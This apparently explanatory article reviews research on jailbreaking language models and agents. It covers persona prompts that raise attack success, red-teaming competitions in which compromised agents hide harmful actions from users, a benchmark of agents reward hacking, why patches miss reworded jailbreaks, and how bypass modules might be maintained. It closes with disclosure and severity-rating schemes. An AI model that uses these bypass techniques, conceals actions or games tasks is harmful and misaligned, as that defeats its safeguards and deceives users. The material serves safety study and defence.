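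In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than in the default state. The biggest increase was from 2% to 58%, for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the results for the attack that uses token probabilities.

| Model | Success rate in the default state | Range across the five personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10–58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6–38% |
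| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72–84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38–86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90–96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92–100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94–98% |

Results for the last three models barely changed, but the attack already worked on them nearly every time, so its success rate had little room to rise. Both Llama 3 models became harder to jailbreak under every personality. Context therefore weakened refusals in some cases and strengthened them in others, sometimes by a lot.

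No personality is safe, either. The prompt that made Llama-2-7B conscientious raised the success rate of the attack in the table by 56 percentage points, but it raised the rewriting attack's rate by only 4 and left the evolutionary attack's unchanged. A developer who tested this prompt against only the rewriting and evolutionary attacks would have thought it nearly harmless.

Personality prompts are a little artificial, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as "English Translator" and "Math Teacher". The jailbreak's success rate was 14% by default. The role prompts' effects ranged from lowering it by 10 points, for a performance engineer, to raising it by 50, for a philosophy tutor. An honest skill might contain instructions like these, which are not jailbreaks. When the researchers left the jailbreak out, none of the harmful requests succeeded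 under the personality prompts.

The exact wording of the context matters too. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B. The order of the traits stayed the same, which they take as evidence that meaning drives the effect, but the paraphrases averaged a higher attack success rate than the original prompt for every trait. For agreeableness, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with the original prompt and 18.4% on average with the paraphrases, compared with 14% by default. Someone who tested only one version of a system prompt could easily have got the direction of the effect wrong.

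The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from Llama-2-13B's internal activations just before it answered, whether the jailbreak would succeed. Its AUROC was about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The states in which the attack succeeded more often also lay further along the classifier's axis, with a correlation of 0.94. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involves only six states and a classifier that predicts individual outcomes will tend to predict their averages as well. For the prompts shared online, which the classifier had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.61. Park and colleagues do not claim that movement along this axis causes the jailbreaks to succeed.

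They propose reporting a measure of stability alongside the attack success rate:

$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{(standard deviation of ASR across states)}$$

For Llama-2-7B, the six success rates in the table's experiment have a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives an SSI of 0.60. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally weak in the default state, but have SSIs of 0.881 and 0.621. Vicuna-7B has the highest SSI, 0.977, because the attack nearly always works on it, so the measure is easy to misread on its own.

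It is unclear how much of this carries over to today's agents. The study tested small models, several generations old, without the classifiers that surround a hosted model. It also covered only system prompts. Park and colleagues list tool use and accumulated conversation history among the things they did not test, and these distinguish an agent from a chatbot with a personality. Because an agent adds more kinds of context, the effect is unlikely to disappear there, but its size could be very different. The attacks were also static, so adaptive ones might do better.

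### What tests of newer agents measure

Large public tests of agents since 2024 have mostly covered manipulation of the agent, often through prompt injection, rather than harmful goals given by its user. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in a competition that Gray Swan organised and AISI hosted. According to The Decoder, they made 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every system failed at least once, and the successful attacks included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions.

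A later competition focused on prompt injection. Gray Swan reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and agents with tools such as e-mail or shopping. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

These rates are weak evidence of how well agents refuse harmful users, partly because the competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it from the user. An attack failed if the agent mentioned the action in its reply. That definition makes sense when the user is the victim, but a user who is the attacker doesn't need the action hidden, so the same run would be a complete success.

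Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks cover misuse, and a separate one covers indirect prompt injection. The misuse benchmarks test how well safeguards hold when someone uses jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons, either in a single message or over several turns. Another benchmark, on reward hacking, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks with no attacker involved.

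On the misuse benchmarks, the headline number is the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt. These are the results for three models that the tracker added in November:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The prompt-injection results instead measure the chance that an agent is compromised within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Argon's 2.3% is not comparable to GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% on chemical misuse, because the two figures measure different failures and the prompt-injection test gives the attacker fifteen times as many tries.

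iAfrica and IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, add that the tracker's team found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Neither gives a figure, and the one-attempt rates can't supply one because they don't cover repeated attempts. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly the safeguards weaken or which models' safeguards last longest.

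Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to game than a public benchmark's but harder for outsiders to check. The more important limitation is that none of these benchmarks tests an agent with tools, memory and a harmful goal from its own user, which is the situation a bypass module creates. The misuse benchmarks measure attempts to get dangerous help through jailbreaks, and the prompt-injection benchmark measures agents whose users are innocent.

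### Pressure over several turns

Better numbers on persistence come from chat. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and attacks that continued over several turns. The models ranked differently under the two methods. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-turn attacks. The rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

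Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Single-prompt attacks succeeded relatively often against Nova 2 Lite, but longer attacks succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of all the models. A buyer who compared only single-prompt results would have ranked it well below its place on longer attacks.

An agent run is also a long exchange, so the multi-turn figures are probably a better guide to agents than the single-turn ones. They are still imperfect, because an attacker in the Cisco tests wrote each new message in response to the model's last answer. Much of the new text in an agent run comes from tools and the model's own earlier steps, and there may be no human replying to the model.

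A model's settings can affect its refusals as much as the conversation does. Turning reasoning mode on or off in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast changed its multi-turn result by more than 40 points. Help Net Security reports that the model was safer with reasoning on, while Infosecurity Magazine reports the opposite, so it is unclear which setting is safer. Either way, an agent framework's developer could change how well a model refuses by choosing a default that seems to affect only speed or cost.

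Test results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the system-level biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Earlier models tested the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, did refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout testing.

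Someone who tested only the production versions would have seen perfect refusal before and after, and missed that one layer had nearly stopped working. This could matter more in an agent than in chat, because a classifier that sees only one step of a task may miss a harmful overall plan that the model itself would have refused.

### What a chat score can predict

A bad chat score is more informative than a good one. If a model answers openly harmful requests in chat, the evidence above gives little reason to expect it to be more careful once it has tools. The Nova results show that even this is only a presumption, but it is a sensible one for a developer deciding which models to test further.

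A good chat score shows that the model can recognise an explicit harmful request when there is little else in the context. This should help at the start of an agent's run. Park and colleagues' study is also mildly encouraging, because its personality prompts never made a model comply with a harmful request that came without a jailbreak. An ordinary skill that changes an agent's tone or role may therefore do little damage by itself. The browser study is a reason not to rely on this, because moving a model from chat to an agent was sometimes enough to make it comply.

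The score is much less informative about an agent that has loaded a bypass module. The module both changes the context and supplies the attack, and a chat test that includes neither can't measure how the two interact. The score also can't show whether the model will treat a false note in its memory as true, whether it will detect a harmful task from one harmless-looking part, or how much of the task it could finish if it didn't refuse.

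To measure these effects separately, an evaluator could give the same harmful tasks to the model in chat, to a plain agent, to an agent with a harmless module, and to an agent with a contained test version of a bypass, and repeat the agent runs with and without stored memory. The harmless module serves as a control. If refusals fall just as much with a module that formats reports, something other than the bypass weakened them, and blocking the bypass would not fix the problem. No fixed adjustment can convert a chat score into an agent score, because the changes in the studies above run to tens of percentage points and go in both directions.

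## Why a patch can stop one wording and miss its variants

Developers often patch a bypass by training a model or a classifier on examples of it. The network learns to refuse or block those examples and some similar inputs. Which inputs count as similar depends on what the network learned from the examples, and nobody specifies this directly.

If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for ransomware, and nearly all the training examples are plain questions in English, the model will probably refuse new questions of the same kind. It may still answer a request in a language with little text online. The model may have learned enough of that language during pretraining, its first stage of training, to answer, but it has seen hardly any refusals in it. Adding a few hundred refusals in that language may fix the problem there without fixing it in other such languages.

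### The 2023 account and what became of it

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this kind of failure mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. A model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so the model understands some inputs that it has not learned to refuse.

They described a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one family of jailbreaks, the user tells the model to begin its answer agreeably. That instruction is harmless by itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the answer has begun agreeably, a refusal is also unlikely to follow.

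More training examples can fill a gap in coverage, but they can't easily remove a conflict between objectives, because honest users give the same kinds of instruction that jailbreaks use. Training a model to refuse all role-play would stop many jailbreaks, but it would also frustrate novelists who use the product. Developers therefore have a reason to patch narrowly, which leaves more room for reworded jailbreaks.

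Researchers still use mismatched generalisation to explain these failures, but they don't treat it as settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks. A model may resist several techniques one at a time and still fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. The paper says its compound attacks confirm mismatched generalisation. The results don't fully establish this, since a combined attack could also succeed by making the conflict between objectives worse.

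If combinations do behave this way, patching becomes much harder. Twenty techniques form 190 pairs, so a developer who has trained a model against each technique separately may still need to cover most of the pairs.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between similar models

Some jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on another's, which suggests that not every jailbreak exploits a quirk of one model's safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when jailbreaks transfer.

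They started from the way models represent text internally. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, its representation, and prompts that the model treats as alike usually have representations close together. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, then measured how far two models agreed about them:

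$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

G_A is the set of links between each prompt and its neighbours in model A, and G_B is the corresponding set for model B. The score is 1 if every prompt has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no prompt has any neighbour in common. The prompts were harmless, so the score can't simply reflect both models refusing the same things.

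The researchers then applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. The researchers measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score, and counted it as successful on a second model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher. They then tested how well strength on the first model predicted success on the second.

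Similarity between models predicted the transfer of strong jailbreaks better when the models were more alike. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity did not reliably rule out transfer.

Angell and colleagues plot the relation but don't give a correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge. They describe it as much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of their models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They also took the representations from the network depth that best predicted transfer, so the relation probably looks somewhat stronger than it would in a new set of models.

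Models from the same family also share much of their training, so shared training, rather than similarity, could explain the transfer. To test this, the researchers trained three models to imitate the answers that a model from another family gave to harmless prompts. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator also became more successful against the model it had imitated. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, but it comes from only three pairs, and imitation training changes more in a model than its neighbour lists.

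Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations, and not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. I think the evidence allows both explanations to be true. Two models may both represent a disguised request very differently from the plain version. Refusals learned from the plain version would then not carry over to the disguised one in either model, and shared representations would explain why safety training fails on the same requests.

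Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, an attacker can develop a replacement bypass on an open-weight model, where the provider sees none of the failed attempts. Partly for this reason, Angell and colleagues recommend putting more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers.

### Identically trained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* how much the list of working jailbreaks changes when the training stays the same.

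The researchers started with existing base models, which had finished pretraining but had no safety training. There were three for each of 25 collections of pretraining text, and those three differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the text. The researchers made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The study counts a jailbreak as working whenever the model doesn't refuse, even if the answer isn't harmful.

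For one collection of text, they trained each of the three base models four times, making twelve models. Of the 3,212 prompts, 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve. Another 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. The other 88.6% either varied between models or worked only some of the time.

The first of these percentages is probably too high and the second too low, because the judge missed many refusals. The average success rate across the 150 models was 52.8% by the judge's labels, and an audit of those labels lowered it to 27.8%.

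To find out how well a jailbreak carries over, the researchers compared models in pairs. They called a prompt reliable on a model if it worked at least nine times in ten. The carry-over rate is the share of the first model's reliable prompts that are also reliable on the second:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{prompts reliable on both models}}{\text{prompts reliable on the first}}$$

The table shows this rate and two other measures. The correlation compares success rates prompt by prompt, corrected for sampling noise. The last column concerns jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the harmful request. It shows how often a template that beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model did worse than that template on the second.

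| What the two models share | Correlation | Carry-over rate | Order of two templates reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining text, but not the base model | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop comes from changing the base model, and changing the text as well makes little further difference. In 2023, Wei and colleagues traced failures to data and training. But models with the same data and training still have noticeably different gaps, so chance during pretraining must also matter.

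A carry-over rate of 75% makes models with the same base look more different than they are. A prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% will reach the nine-in-ten threshold in only about 68% of 20-answer tests, even if the model is unchanged. Only one of the 240,825 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models with the same base showed a large reversal, where the prompt worked at least nine times in ten on one model and at most one time in ten on the other.

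Chang and colleagues' figures imply that about 22% of the prompts were reliable on any given model, so two models with unrelated weaknesses would have a carry-over rate of about 22%. The rate for models that share neither text nor base model is much higher, at 58.7%. However, all of these models had the same safety training, which probably explains some of the carry-over.

In another experiment, more relevant to patches, the researchers replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the data in the first stage of post-training, with the same number from other public sources. The correlation was only 0.558 between models with the same base but different safety examples, and 0.470 when the bases also differed. In this experiment, changing the safety examples affected which jailbreaks worked much more than a new pretraining run did.

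That is mildly encouraging for developers who want to disrupt a module without pretraining a new model. But a patch normally adds examples to the existing set, whereas this experiment replaced the whole set. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as how often they contained refusals. And when some jailbreaks stop working, others can start, leaving just as many that work.

The study also offers some evidence that representations matter. Earlier research had found a direction in models' internal activations that tracks refusal. Chang and colleagues took a model and, for each prompt, set its position along this direction to match that of a model from another pretraining run. Changing this one number per prompt made the first model's pattern of failures more like the second's, closing about half the gap to the level of agreement between models with the same base. When they assigned the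 numbers to the wrong prompts, the patterns moved further apart. Part of the difference between the models therefore seems to lie in how strongly each one represents a particular prompt as something to refuse.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and none was paired with a classifier. The same gap appeared at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger models, but nobody has checked by pretraining a flagship model three times.

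### From wordings to techniques

A patch may block the known wordings of a jailbreak but leave the technique behind them working. A developer learns of a bypass from particular texts, in a report or its own logs, and trains the model on them. The patch then covers those texts and any others the model treats as similar. But the technique can produce far more texts than the developer has seen. Some will probably be different enough to get through, and an attacker needs to find only one.

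A patch can plausibly stop one wording and miss its variants because there are too many possible texts for a developer to train on them all. For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, including ways of framing a request, supporting devices such as false authority, encodings, and follow-up messages. Even with restrictions on which blocks could go together, they counted more than 100 million combinations.

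But a network that has seen enough varied examples of a jailbreak may learn what they have in common, and then block rewritten versions too. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the answer could differ between techniques. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the technique from the Amazon report. If the tests included enough new wordings, the classifier would be an example of a patch that blocks a technique across wordings.

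Timm and colleagues designed their test on the assumption that public jailbreak texts become less effective while their mechanisms transfer. This was not a finding of the test, and the main text of their report does not compare original prompts with adapted ones.

Their results fit the second half of the assumption, since new versions of public mechanisms worked on two of the four companies' latest models. But they didn't test the originals as a control, so we can't tell whether the rewriting helped. The same mechanisms failed against the other two companies' models, so rewriting doesn't always make a technique work.

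Chang and colleagues' study provides some indirect evidence. Their safety training data included many jailbreaks, some from real users, and they removed any test prompt whose text overlapped with it. The remaining jailbreaks still worked about 28% of the time, after correction for the judge's errors. So training on tens of thousands of examples left many unseen jailbreaks working, at least in very small models. The study can't show whether the overlapping prompts had stopped working, because the researchers removed them.

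They also separated a template's general strength from its fit with a particular request, using 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. Between models with the same pretraining text but different bases, the correlation was 0.772. After the researchers subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty, it fell to 0.421. For models with the same base, it was still 0.946. A template's general strength therefore carries over between models better than its fit with a particular request. Because each template is an exact text, this analysis tested reusable wordings, not techniques.

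There is little direct evidence that exact wordings stop working over time. Forum members in Check Point's reports said that easy public prompts had disappeared. They may be right, but they were describing their own experience and hadn't run a test. It would be surprising if a specific text kept working as well after a provider trained on it. None of these studies measured how much longer the technique lasts, which is what matters for a maintained module.

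### Which parts of a module should age first

A bypass module can contain several parts, and the evidence above gives reasons to expect them to fail at different times.

| Part of the module | What should make it fail | Expected ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored jailbreak texts | A patch trained on them, or a new base model | Fast |
| Rules for choosing a text for each model or request | A new base model or new safety data | Fast, even without a patch aimed at the module |
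| Methods for writing new versions of a technique | Training on many varied examples of the technique | Slower |
| Dependence on a weakness, such as a filter that judges messages separately | A redesign of the safeguard | Slowest, but possibly sudden |
| Code that loads the module and keeps it active | A change to the agent framework | Unaffected by patches to the model |

A maintainer might test a set of templates on one version of a model and write a selection rule that makes the module try the best one first. In Chang and colleagues' study, the best of the 91 templates remained the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training on the same base model, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A module can therefore get worse when a company releases a model with a new base, even if the company has never seen the module, and users might mistake this for a patch.

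The damage may be modest, because a template that is no longer the most effective can still work well. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model had a success rate only about 7% lower, in relative terms, on a model from another pretraining run. A module that can try a second and third template would probably work almost as well as before, but a module with only one template has no fallback.

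Jailbreak techniques should keep working longer than the specific texts that use them, though not equally long across all models and domains. Timm and colleagues found that some of their building blocks raised success rates on both vulnerable models and in every domain they tested, while others helped in one domain but had little effect, or even lowered success rates, in another. A technique with broad effects is more likely to work on a new model, but developers also have more reason to study it, so they may patch it sooner.

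A module with ten jailbreak techniques could seem durable for a year and then stop working in an afternoon when the developer redesigns the safeguard, because several techniques can exploit the same weakness.

These expectations could be wrong, and an experiment could show it. A tester would write, say, 200 wordings of one technique before any patch, check that they work, and give a random half of them to the developer. After the patch, the tester would run both halves again and compare how far their success rates had fallen:

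$$g = \frac{\text{fall in success on the withheld wordings}}{\text{fall in success on the disclosed wordings}}$$

If g is close to 0, the patch stopped the disclosed wordings but missed the technique behind them, and if g is close to 1, it also worked against the technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both halves worked 80% of the time before the patch, and that afterwards the disclosed half works 5% of the time and the withheld half 60%. The success rate fell by 75 percentage points for the disclosed half and 20 for the withheld half, so g is 20/75, or about 0.27, and the patch has left the technique mostly intact.

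The random split matters because wordings written after the patch may be better or worse than the old ones. The tester would also need many answers to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five in Angell and colleagues' data, the scores for ten answers to the same prompt ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so a single replay can make it look as if a bypass has stopped working when it hasn't.

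If g were near 1 across many techniques and several developers, that would refute the claim that patches usually stop only specific wordings. A maintainer who rewrote the stored texts after each patch would then gain almost nothing. The claim would also be wrong if disclosed texts kept working as long as fresh ones, because patches would then not be stopping even the exact wordings.

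## How bypasses are reported and rated

A developer may discover a bypass through its own monitoring, but outsiders also find them and have to decide whom to tell. Once it learns of a bypass, the developer has to decide how serious it is and how quickly to act.

### From discovery to a decision

Some AI companies have no good way for independent researchers to report a jailbreak privately. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. Google relies on feedback buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an e-mail address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence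 that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

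Telling other companies about jailbreaks matters because some transfer between models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, likewise describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Companies can share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this channel. They also consider it unclear whether someone bound by one company's bounty agreement may warn another company.

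Finally, the researcher can publish the jailbreak, which pressures the developer and warns everyone at once. But attackers can use it until a patch arrives, and the maintainer of a bypass module can add it to the next version.

Developers don't have to act on a report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and even it finds that companies dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. Anthropic's one firm promise is to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

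### Bugs and bypasses

Software companies have dealt with similar reports for decades. The person who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has helped when a flaw affects several companies.

*From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how far this approach suits AI. It distinguishes flaws in software from ways around an AI system's safeguards. Unlike an attack on a software bug, a jailbreak can succeed even when the software runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. According to Professional Security, the two organisations suggest principles for programmes that pay for reports of safeguard bypasses and for those that only receive them.

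CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes flaws in machine-learning models from ordinary software bugs because data shapes a model, whereas a programmer writes the logic of ordinary software. Flaws in models are therefore harder to identify precisely, but they can be easy to exploit. This makes a jailbreak report harder to act on. With an ordinary bug, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, correct them and rerun the reporter's demonstration. With a jailbreak, there may be no faulty line, the demonstration may work only some of the time, and a fix may also block honest requests.

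Fixing jailbreaks one at a time also wouldn't eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is a good reason to distrust claims that a model is jailbreak-proof. But it shows only that a successful prompt exists, and a prompt that takes a year to find is a much smaller problem than one that takes an afternoon.

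Despite these differences, the two UK bodies think bounty programmes could help for much the same reason that disclosure makes ordinary software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### The argument that reporting is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, point to missing inboxes for reports and also argue that developers have reasons not to want reports. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has an incentive to rate a universal jailbreak as less serious, because admitting that one got through would weaken that claim. It may also fear lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Researchers who expect to be ignored or forbidden to speak may post their findings on social media or sell them.

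They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period, and let them inform governments and other affected companies.
- Each developer should publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, ideally with an independent appeal.
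- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover both cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and ways to stop the attacks.

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on one scale, notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time, and pay the finders once an embargo ended. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks, which would be much better evidence of how long bypasses last than anything developers now release. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a small step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports to CERT/CC.

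The complaint about missing and restrictive channels is well supported, since anyone can read the programmes' terms. The claim that developers understate severity is less well supported. It rests on incentives and the two men's own dealings with companies, without a comparison between developers' grades and independent ones. The two men also have an interest in the outcome, because FAR.AI does the kind of testing that a clearinghouse might pay for. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. These objections don't justify the present arrangement, in which a researcher with a dangerous finding may have nobody to send it to.

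### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Independent grading needs a scale that people outside the company can use. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

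- **Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
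- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

A rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the rater stops and assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous the jailbreak is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

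Without the rule about zero gain, a popular prompt that worked on many tasks could get a high total score even if it gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database query, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

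Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws in a program and only two are real. An expert can probably pick out the real ones, but a novice can't, so the model hasn't replaced the expertise the novice lacks. Anthropic would lower the score for that reason.

Raters can raise the provisional level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is very dangerous by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another unresolved one. A narrow, unreliable technique can therefore still receive a high rating if it reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. The rule also stops a developer from arguing a rating down after adding up the scores, though a developer that grades its own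 model can still give low scores to begin with.

The discoverability axis gives a jailbreak a higher score if a researcher posts it online than if they report it in confidence. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if developers use the rating to decide what to fix first, it rewards the publication that private reporting is supposed to replace.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

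Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model discovering the flaw, and rates the discovery as if it happened at different times.

In the December 2021 version, by assumption, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker a large capability gain, so the rater goes on to score the other axes and the rating is severe. In the present-day version, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops at CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both versions, and the rating is lower only because other tools can now find the flaw.

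This is consistent with the rule about floors, because a floor applies to one assessment and a later assessment starts again with the tools available at the time.

A jailbreak's severity can therefore change while it keeps working. It could lose all its importance over the years without anybody patching it. But if a technique that was harmless on an old model still worked on a much more capable successor, it could unlock abilities that no other tool offered, and its rating would rise.

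The moving baseline also makes one company's ratings depend on what other companies release. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model gives attackers little extra, so the jailbreak's rating falls. The lower rating may be right for a developer deciding what to fix, but attackers are no worse off, because they can use the rival's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's summary of its tests, similarly argues that security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can access. Every jailbreak of one company's model could therefore be rated low while the industry still had a serious problem.

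### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The forum is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum advises against relying on the framework until then.

The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a rating from low to critical.

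| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack ability close to that of the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and doesn't adapt to others | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated task |
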